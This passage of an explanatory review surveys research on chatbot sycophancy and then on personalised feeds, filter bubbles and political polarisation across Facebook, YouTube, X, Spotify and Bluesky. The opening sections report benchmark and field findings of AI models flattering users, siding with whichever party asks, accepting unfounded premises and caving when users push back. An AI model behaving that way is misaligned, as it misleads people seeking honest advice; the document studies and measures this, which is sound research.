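Many of these tests need a claim that is clearly right or wrong, and personal advice seldom contains one. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for social sycophancy, which Yang and colleagues used for the scores in the table above. Several of the benchmark's creators also worked on the quarrel experiment. The benchmark draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect someone's face by affirming them or by avoiding challenging them.

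The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with ones that people had written.

| Behaviour | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassuring the user about their feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or vague suggestions in place of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's premise without questioning it | 88% | 60% |

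The human rate is not necessarily the right one, because reassurance can be what someone needs and some hedging is sensible after hearing one side of a story. The benchmark therefore also uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still protected the writer's face 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters.

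The most convincing test measures *moral sycophancy*, or siding with whoever is asking. The researchers took 1,591 disputes in which Reddit had judged that the writer was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the disputes. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. A chatbot whose morals merely differed from Reddit's would have sided with the same party in both versions of a dispute.

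Attempts to lower the scores had mixed success. When the researchers told GPT-4o to cut back on these behaviours where appropriate, it overcorrected on framing. On the advice questions, it accepted the user's framing 58 points less often than people did, but still validated users 71 points more often. Rewriting the forum posts in the third person worked better for validation, cutting GPT-4o's excess over the human rate from 76 points to 32, but the model then accepted the writer's framing slightly more often.

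The researchers also used preference training on a small Llama model, favouring the less affirming answer wherever people had not affirmed the user. On advice questions, the model's validation rate fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. This fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which preference training reduces sycophancy if the comparisons reward correction. But the training hardly changed how often the model accepted a user's framing. Challenging a premise may be harder to teach because the model must first detect that the premise is questionable.

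### Sycophancy in real conversations

Benchmarks use cases chosen to elicit flattery, so they cannot show how often a chatbot flatters people in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company selected about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. It then used a Claude model to judge whether the replies pushed back when they should, held their position when challenged and kept praise in proportion.

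It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

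Chatbots were more sycophantic when users pushed back or seemed closed to disagreement. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest, and people pushed back most often about relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without any profile, the 14 models gave undeserved agreement to 34.2% of invented messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, and to 14% of those that signalled a lot.

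Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, and other chatbots may do better or worse. The 9% figure cannot be compared with the much higher ELEPHANT rates because the two studies measure different things.

### Has it fallen?

Sycophancy has fallen in some newer models, but not in all of them or on every measure. Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write practice conversations about relationships, and trained its next models on them. To test these models, it gave them the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and improved on other topics too. Anthropic does not claim that the practice conversations caused the drop, because it changed many things between the two models.

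OpenAI's record is more uneven. The company said when it released GPT-5 that it had worked to minimise sycophancy. In 22% of disputes on ELEPHANT, GPT-5 told both parties that they were not in the wrong, down from 40% for GPT-4o. But it was the most likely of all 11 models to accept an unfounded assumption, such as a user's belief that their partner does not care about them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the widest recent comparison in October 2026. When the 14 models had no information about the user, their rates of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. A developer can therefore get the rate very low, at least on messages like these. The newest models in the comparison included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the latest, so these figures may not hold for today's leading chatbots.

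## Do personalised feeds narrow what people see and leave them with less in common?

Sunstein worried that the Daily Me would reduce both chance encounters and common experiences. These need separate measures, because chance encounters depend on the variety in one person's feed, while common experiences depend on the overlap between different people's feeds. Researchers have used "filter bubble" for both problems, which partly explains why their findings seem to conflict.

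### Variety and overlap

Suppose a service carries posts about cooking, football, politics and music. Two users, Ana and Ben, each start with a feed split evenly between cooking and football.

| | Ana sees | Ben sees | Topics per person | Share of feed in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cooking, football | cooking, football | 2 | 100% |
| Only overlap falls | cooking, football | politics, music | 2 | 0% |
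| Only variety falls | cooking | cooking | 1 | 100% |

A recommender that follows individual tastes closely could leave Ana's and Ben's feeds with less in common without narrowing either, while one that shows everybody the most popular items could narrow both feeds and make them identical.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, combine the two measures. They place every item on a line according to its genre and define

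filter bubble effect = variance between users' average genres / average variance within each user's items

If Ana watches films at points 0 and 2 on the line and Ben watches films at 4 and 6, their averages are 1 and 5. The variance between those averages is 4 and the variance within each person's films is 1, so the ratio is 4. If both switch to popular films at 2 and 4, the ratio drops to zero, although neither watches a wider range than before. Something similar happened in Anwar and colleagues' simulations, where recommendations that drew on past consumption weakened the filter bubble by steering users towards the same hits, but hardly changed the range each user consumed.

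What a study counts also matters. Ana and Ben could both see plenty of politics but never the same party's politicians, or follow the same party but never see the same post. Readers can therefore infer little about viewpoints from a finding about topics, and little from either about whether two people have seen the same thing.

### Facebook's ranking and its users' choices

The best-known early measurement of the viewpoints people see in their feeds came from Facebook itself. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used data on 10.1 million Americans who stated their political leaning on their profiles. It examined links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from the six months beginning in July 2014, and scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it. A story counted as cross-cutting if it appealed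 mostly to the other side. The study then compared what people's friends shared, what appeared in their feeds and what they clicked on.

If Facebook users had received news from random other users, about 45% of the hard news reaching liberals and 40% of that reaching conservatives would have been cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the other political side. Among the stories their friends actually shared, the figures were 24% for liberals and 35% for conservatives. Facebook's ranking then made a cross-cutting story less likely to appear than an agreeable one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. When stories did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click on the cross-cutting ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

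The ranking effect is small in absolute terms. Those ratios would lower the cross-cutting share of stories shared by friends from 24% to about 22.5% for liberals, and from 35% to about 34% for conservatives. AFP (2015) quoted Facebook's overall cross-cutting shares as 28.9% of the hard news people saw and 24.9% of what they clicked on.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. This is clearly right for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm removed slightly more than their choices about what to click. The conclusion therefore holds for liberals only if choosing friends counts as a choice about news, and Bakshy and colleagues note that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family and work.

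The sample was also unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers' follow-up note, explains that only 25% of active adult users in the United States gave an identifiable ideology, and that men and frequent visitors were more likely to do so. The study traced only links that friends had shared, whereas feeds like TikTok's and X's also draw on strangers' posts, so the algorithm determines much more of what people see. The 2014 figures are therefore better treated as a historical record than as an estimate for feeds today.

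### Separating the algorithm from the viewer

Facebook's ranking took account of which sites a person had clicked on before, so even the algorithm's share of the effect partly reflected the person's earlier choices. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate film viewers. Telling the simulated viewers to seek out films beyond their usual tastes changed the variety of their recommendations more than switching to a different recommender did. A narrow feed is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm narrowed it.

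Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, got around this by using four bots to imitate each viewer. They took 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of real Americans. Most of these histories contained a good deal of far-right material. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos as the person. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the last chose at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

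All four bots had the same viewing history, so any later difference came from whether they followed the person or the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. This gap was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, which counts against the idea that YouTube's recommendations gradually lead viewers towards extreme videos. Another experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

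The researchers also measured how long a partisan viewing history affects YouTube's recommendations. Their bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage became moderate on average in about the same time, but it still offered a few far-right videos after 90. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

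These results apply to YouTube on desktop computers in early 2023, several years after the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. The bots also squeezed months of viewing into two or three days. Partisanship also differs from variety, since a feed of nothing but moderate news would be less partisan than most people's viewing and could easily be more monotonous. The histories don't show what people would choose without recommendations either, because YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in them.

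Other recommenders may narrow what people see more. In *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) simulated readers' clicks on seven news recommenders over several rounds, starting from real reading records from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper. With most of the recommenders, users' lists covered fewer topics as the rounds went on, and readers formed tighter groups with fewer links between groups. The simulated readers could not get bored and go elsewhere, so the narrowing might be weaker with a real audience.

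### Search results

Pariser's two screenshots for "Egypt" came from a search engine, and researchers have since checked search results with much better data. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recruited several hundred Americans around the elections of 2018 and 2020. A browser extension saved the results pages from their everyday searches. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did, and compared the average score for strong Republicans with that for strong Democrats.

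| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed is close to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in overall browsing that year matches the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in age, other characteristics and search wording largely explained the small gap in Google's results. A loaded question may well return a slanted page, but people with opposite politics who typed the same question would probably get much the same results.

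This may not hold for every subject. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, used bots to search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for information about the Israel-Palestine conflict and for ordinary queries such as "how to tie a tie". The bots appeared to be in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. Some also used the local language, and some had first visited 20 news pages to build a browsing history. Results differed more than earlier audits had found, especially between locations and for searches about the conflict. Browsing history also changed the results on Google and DuckDuckGo, though neither company lists it as a factor. Results from Yahoo, which says it uses browsing history, varied the least.

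Tailoring results by location does not depend on what a user believes, so it is not strictly mirroring. It can still leave people in Israel and Saudi Arabia reading different accounts of the same war. What they read then overlaps less, even if each person's results are as varied as before.

### Recommendations from a language model

A recommender built on a language model might mirror political views more closely, because the model can recognise both what a video argues and which viewers liked it. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this with 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 Americans. For each session, they gave a language model summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of 30 videos from YouTube's sidebar. They asked it to rank the 30 for that person, without mentioning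 politics. The main results come from right-leaning sessions because there were few left-leaning ones.

In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the viewer's political leaning had a 50% chance of ranking above one that did not, the same as in a random order. When each of three language models ordered the videos instead, that chance rose to between 59% and 71%, and the top ten videos became less politically varied. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such material, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

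The models did get better at their assigned task. A video on one of the viewer's main topics had a 57–61% chance of ranking above one on another topic, compared with 51% in YouTube's order. Topic and politics are hard to separate in ordinary viewing, so the researchers also built artificial sessions in which every video was about the same subject. After a history of strongly conservative videos on immigration, strongly conservative videos had an 80–89% chance of ranking above the others. The models' rankings therefore reflected the viewer's politics as well as their interests.

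Much of this narrowing comes from matching text to text, which does not require a sophisticated model. A simpler program that ranked videos by the similarity of their summaries favoured the viewer's side 69% of the time. The narrowing also depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the language models to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material, political variety returned to roughly YouTube's level, and the match on topic stayed slightly better than YouTube's.

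No viewers saw the reordered lists, so the experiment measures what a recommender would offer, not what people would watch. The 50% figure for YouTube describes only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already selected for the viewer. Those 30 could lean to one side even if YouTube ordered them neutrally.

### Podcasts and songs in common

The strongest experiment on overlap ran on Spotify in April and May 2019. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All saw a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try". For a randomly chosen group, a model picked the ten using each person's music listening and demographic details. Everyone else saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

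The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Each s is the share of a person's listening in one of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to a single category scores 0. An even split between two gives 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. The researchers measured differences between people by how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix in their group.

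Personalised suggestions increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the suggestions reduced the average variety of a person's listening, measured by entropy, by 11.5% and increased the differences between listeners by 6%. Individual listening narrowed and people had less in common, as Sunstein had feared, but the changes were modest. Most of the effect came from the part of the app with the suggestions. Elsewhere in the app, variety fell by 3.3% and the differences between people did not change detectably.

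The drop in individual variety is less certain than the random assignment suggests. Personalisation led more people to try a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups differed slightly. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect for people who would have listened with or without personalisation, and also found a drop. But most people in the trial played no podcasts, and the rest had at most two weeks to listen. Some podcasts also have several category labels, so a single podcast can make a person's listening look varied. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from personalised suggestions having fewer labels.

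An older study of music, *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014), found instead that listeners had more in common after they began getting recommendations. The recommendations came from an add-on for Apple's iTunes that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. The study compared 858 people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with 858 similar people who installed it later, using the songs that each group added to their libraries. Among the early users, the share of pairs who had added at least one artist in common rose from 24% before March to 46% afterwards, while among the later users it stayed at about 20%. The early users also explored more artists.

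Part of the reason is that they acquired more music. Two people who each choose ten artists at random from 1,000 have about a 10% chance of sharing at least one, which rises to about 33% if they each choose 20. Hosanagar and colleagues removed this effect by drawing equal numbers of songs from each period. The share of pairs with an artist in common still rose from 24% to 35%, so the recommendations also seem to have drawn people towards the same artists. However, users chose when to install the add-on, and some may have done so because their interest in music was already growing.

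The two results are compatible. Spotify compared personalised suggestions with a list shared by people of the same age, gender and country, so there was a lot of overlap for personalisation to remove. The iTunes study compared getting the add-on's recommendations with finding music without them. The studies also used different measures, and two people who each add a hundred new artists may share more of them than before but still have very different tastes overall. Whether personalisation reduces overlap therefore depends on what it replaces. A personal feed that replaces a front page or an evening news bulletin will probably leave people with less in common, while one that replaces browsing alone may leave them with more.

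*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared the audiences that news sites received through Google with those that arrived in other ways. Participants' political positions were measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the variance in position among a site's visitors averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. The audiences that came through Google were therefore somewhat more politically mixed on average, though people with different politics may have read different articles on the same site.

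When a language model writes something for one person, nobody else sees it unless that person shares it. Ana and Ben could each get a daily football summary and never read the same sentence. That may matter little if both summaries describe the same match, since Ana and Ben could still talk about the goals. It would matter more for a story or a song, because people discuss the work itself.

### Why having things in common might matter

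Sunstein's case for common experiences is mainly political, but they also have an everyday benefit. People get more out of a film their friends have seen too, because they can talk about it. Economists call this a positive externality, a benefit that one person's choice brings to others. Hosanagar and colleagues quote Pattie Maes, who built one of the first recommenders, as saying that people also choose a film because everyone is talking about it. A recommender that predicts only how much someone will enjoy a film leaves out the benefit of being able to talk about it with others.

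Boothby, Clark and Bargh tested part of this argument in *Shared Experiences Are Amplified* (2014). Students tasted chocolate next to another person, who was either tasting the same chocolate or looking at pictures. The two did not talk. Students liked pleasant chocolate more when the other person was tasting it too, and liked very bitter chocolate less. Sharing an experience seems to intensify it, whether it is good or bad. The samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

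Shared experiences can also bring people closer. In experiments by Wolf and Tomasello (2020), two-and-a-half-year-olds watched a short film beside an unfamiliar adult, who either watched it with them or read a book. Children approached the adult more quickly afterwards if they had watched the film together. In *Merged Minds*, Rossignac-Milon and colleagues (2021) studied *shared reality* in adults, the sense that another person sees the world as they do. People who felt more of it with a partner or a new acquaintance also felt closer to that person, though closeness could be a cause of the feeling as well as a result.

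The claim that personalised feeds weaken people's bonds is a much longer step from there. In the chocolate and film experiments, each person knew that someone beside them was having the same experience at the same moment. Two friends who watch the same clip on their own phones, on different days, have overlapping feeds but may never find out. People whose feeds differ can also share an experience, as when someone sends a friend a clip that the friend's feed would not have shown and they laugh about it together. Overlap between feeds is therefore only a rough guide to how much experience people share.

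The claim also depends on personalisation having removed much of what people have in common, which includes jobs, families, weather and football results as well as media. A 6% increase in the differences between podcast listeners does not show that. A direct test would randomly assign pairs of friends to similar or separate feeds for some months, then measure how much they talk and how close they feel.

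## Do personalised feeds make people more polarised?

A feed that shows people mostly their own side may leave their politics unchanged, since they probably agreed with most of it already. Several teams have tested whether feeds affect political attitudes by running randomised experiments on real platforms. Some found no effect and others found small ones, but the experiments changed different things about the feeds and measured different kinds of polarisation.

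### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved some users from the default algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, they spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

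Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the worry about echo chambers more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). Using Facebook's estimates of its users' politics, they found that the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources in between. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

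The experiment involved 23,377 consenting users. For a random half, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed from 24 September to 23 December. These posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because posts from sources in between replaced more of the like-minded ones.

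The researchers had preregistered eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and none changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. They also found no effects in the particular groups they examined, such as people with extreme views or people who had seen a lot of like-minded content before.

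One reason may be that little of a Facebook feed is about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. People in the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, so perhaps 18 were political, and about ten of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third removes three or four posts a day. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for different groups of users. Nyhan and colleagues also reduced non-political posts from like-minded sources, since a like-minded friend's holiday photos can carry political cues too.

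A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to the science news portal Scimex, this cut political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarisation.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the ordinary Facebook feed, which the control group saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

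Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The emergency measures may therefore account for a good part of the 40.9%, and the figure may overstate how much the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. The size of the measures' contribution is unclear because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods did not match exactly.

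According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the researchers had not discussed the changes widely, though Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) reports that the researchers stood by their results, and criticises how little the public still knew about what the measures did.

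The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the findings about polarisation. Still, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, and Facebook's usual algorithm might have polarised people more. The criticism applies less to the like-minded-sources experiment, because both groups used the algorithmic feed and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

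### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built their own video site so that they didn't have to rely on a platform. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

The first experiment was about gun control, and the next two were about the minimum wage. Each person started with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five in total. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

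The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched that came from their own side, by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But their views on the issue, measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly moved. The exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. These effects did not appear in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with a different sample. Affective polarisation did not change detectably.

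These experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale, depending on the experiment. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on each of the five-point questions in the scale. The design could also detect persuasion, since moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

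The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme material. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme throughout or became more extreme. The series that became more extreme had no detectable extra effect on participants' views.

The slanted and balanced lists differed by only one recommendation in four, and the resulting change in viewing was less than one extra video per session, with sessions averaging 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such recommendations might have an effect over months or years, or after shorter exposure in a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations also did not draw on anyone's viewing history, so the experiments tested a slanted supply of videos, which is one likely result of personalisation, rather than a recommender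 that learns about its user.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took something away from people who had been using an algorithmic feed, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The study followed 4,965 active American users, 76% of whom were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

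Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table compares those who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finding the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
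| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The priorities in the first row were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations. People who switched the algorithm on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current news.

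Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by a statistically insignificant 0.02.

Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation. People who switched the algorithm on changed some of their opinions without coming to dislike the other party more. Moving to the right can also make people more moderate, if they start out liberal. But the change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the two sides' opinions probably moved slightly further apart, though Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare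 such groups reliably.

### Why switching off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow the accounts they discover through the algorithm. Among 2,387 participants whose follows were checked after the experiment, those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, posts by conservative accounts made up about 24% of these people's chronological feeds, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched.

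Someone who has used the algorithm for years may already follow most of the accounts it would promote, so they keep seeing those accounts after switching to a chronological feed. This could also explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the Meta experiment. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook altogether did reduce polarisation in a 2018 experiment. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, although it also changes much else about a person's day.

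The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the lasting effect is inferred from the accounts people followed. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who want more control over their feed might react differently to an algorithm.

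### Is this mirroring?

X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, and for Republicans and Independents from 52.4% to 54.2%. A feed that mirrored its users' politics would have shown more conservative posts to Republicans too, but more liberal ones to Democrats. The algorithm also cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%.

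X came closer to mirroring when it promoted political activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. Users also chose which recommended accounts to follow, and the conservative posts seem to have persuaded mainly people already open to them.

X's feed may also have mirrored people's reactions, which can differ from their beliefs. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research suggesting that X shows posts designed to provoke anger more often to Democrats than to Republicans. One of the researchers suggested that Democrats may engage more often with posts they disagree with, or that X may have more right-wing content, but did not want to guess which. If Democrats argue with conservative posts more often, a feed could show them more of those posts just by following their behaviour.

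Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but weak evidence for the filter bubble, because much of the effect may come from the algorithm favouring one side for all users. The owner's preferences could contribute to such a bias, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

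### Changing how much hostility people see

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues suspected that the tone of political posts matters more than which side they come from. They studied 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, using a browser extension that reordered each person's feed as it loaded. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

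After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent seven days in one of two trials. One trial moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The other added about eleven hostile posts a day that matched each participant's politics. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after.

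People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but this effect did not appear in the survey afterwards. Most participants had not noticed any change to their experience of X, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

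Piccardi and colleagues calculate that these shifts are as large as three or more years of the long-run rise in affective polarisation in the United States. However, a survey the day after a one-week trial cannot show that the effect would last for years. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the reduction trial runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small.

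A longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared five ways of giving people more constructive posts or more reliable news with the platforms' normal ranking. On average across the five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because they felt warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own.

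That result is only just statistically significant and was one of ten main outcomes, so by itself it is modest evidence. It is strengthened by the fact that all five versions had effects in the same direction. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly. Many participants dropped out of the surveys, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

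On Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. A feed built to maximise engagement showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage than a chronological feed did before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

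Over eight weeks, users of the engagement feed came to think that people in their network disliked the other party more, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. An online summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, also reports no detectable change in how extreme their views on issues were. Any rise in their own hostility was small and not statistically significant. The feed therefore affected how hostile people thought others were more clearly than how hostile they were themselves. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ elsewhere.

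### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the experiments removed different things. Nyhan and colleagues removed agreeable posts, most of which were probably harmless. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. In Piccardi and colleagues' reduction trial, people saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day, assuming the 158 posts an average user saw daily included the average share of hostile ones. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the difference in how many hostile posts they removed is very large. It suggests that how a feed treats hostile posts matters more for affective polarisation than how many agreeable posts it shows.

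Simply showing people more posts from the other side may not reduce polarisation either. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments of this kind have found both decreases and increases. An opponent's post can be a reasonable argument or an insult, and the two probably have different effects.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political content made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, it made up about half of the algorithmic feed on X and a similar share of the chronological one. A change to political content can therefore affect far more of an X user's feed. X's users may also be more interested in politics, which could make their opinions easier or harder to change.

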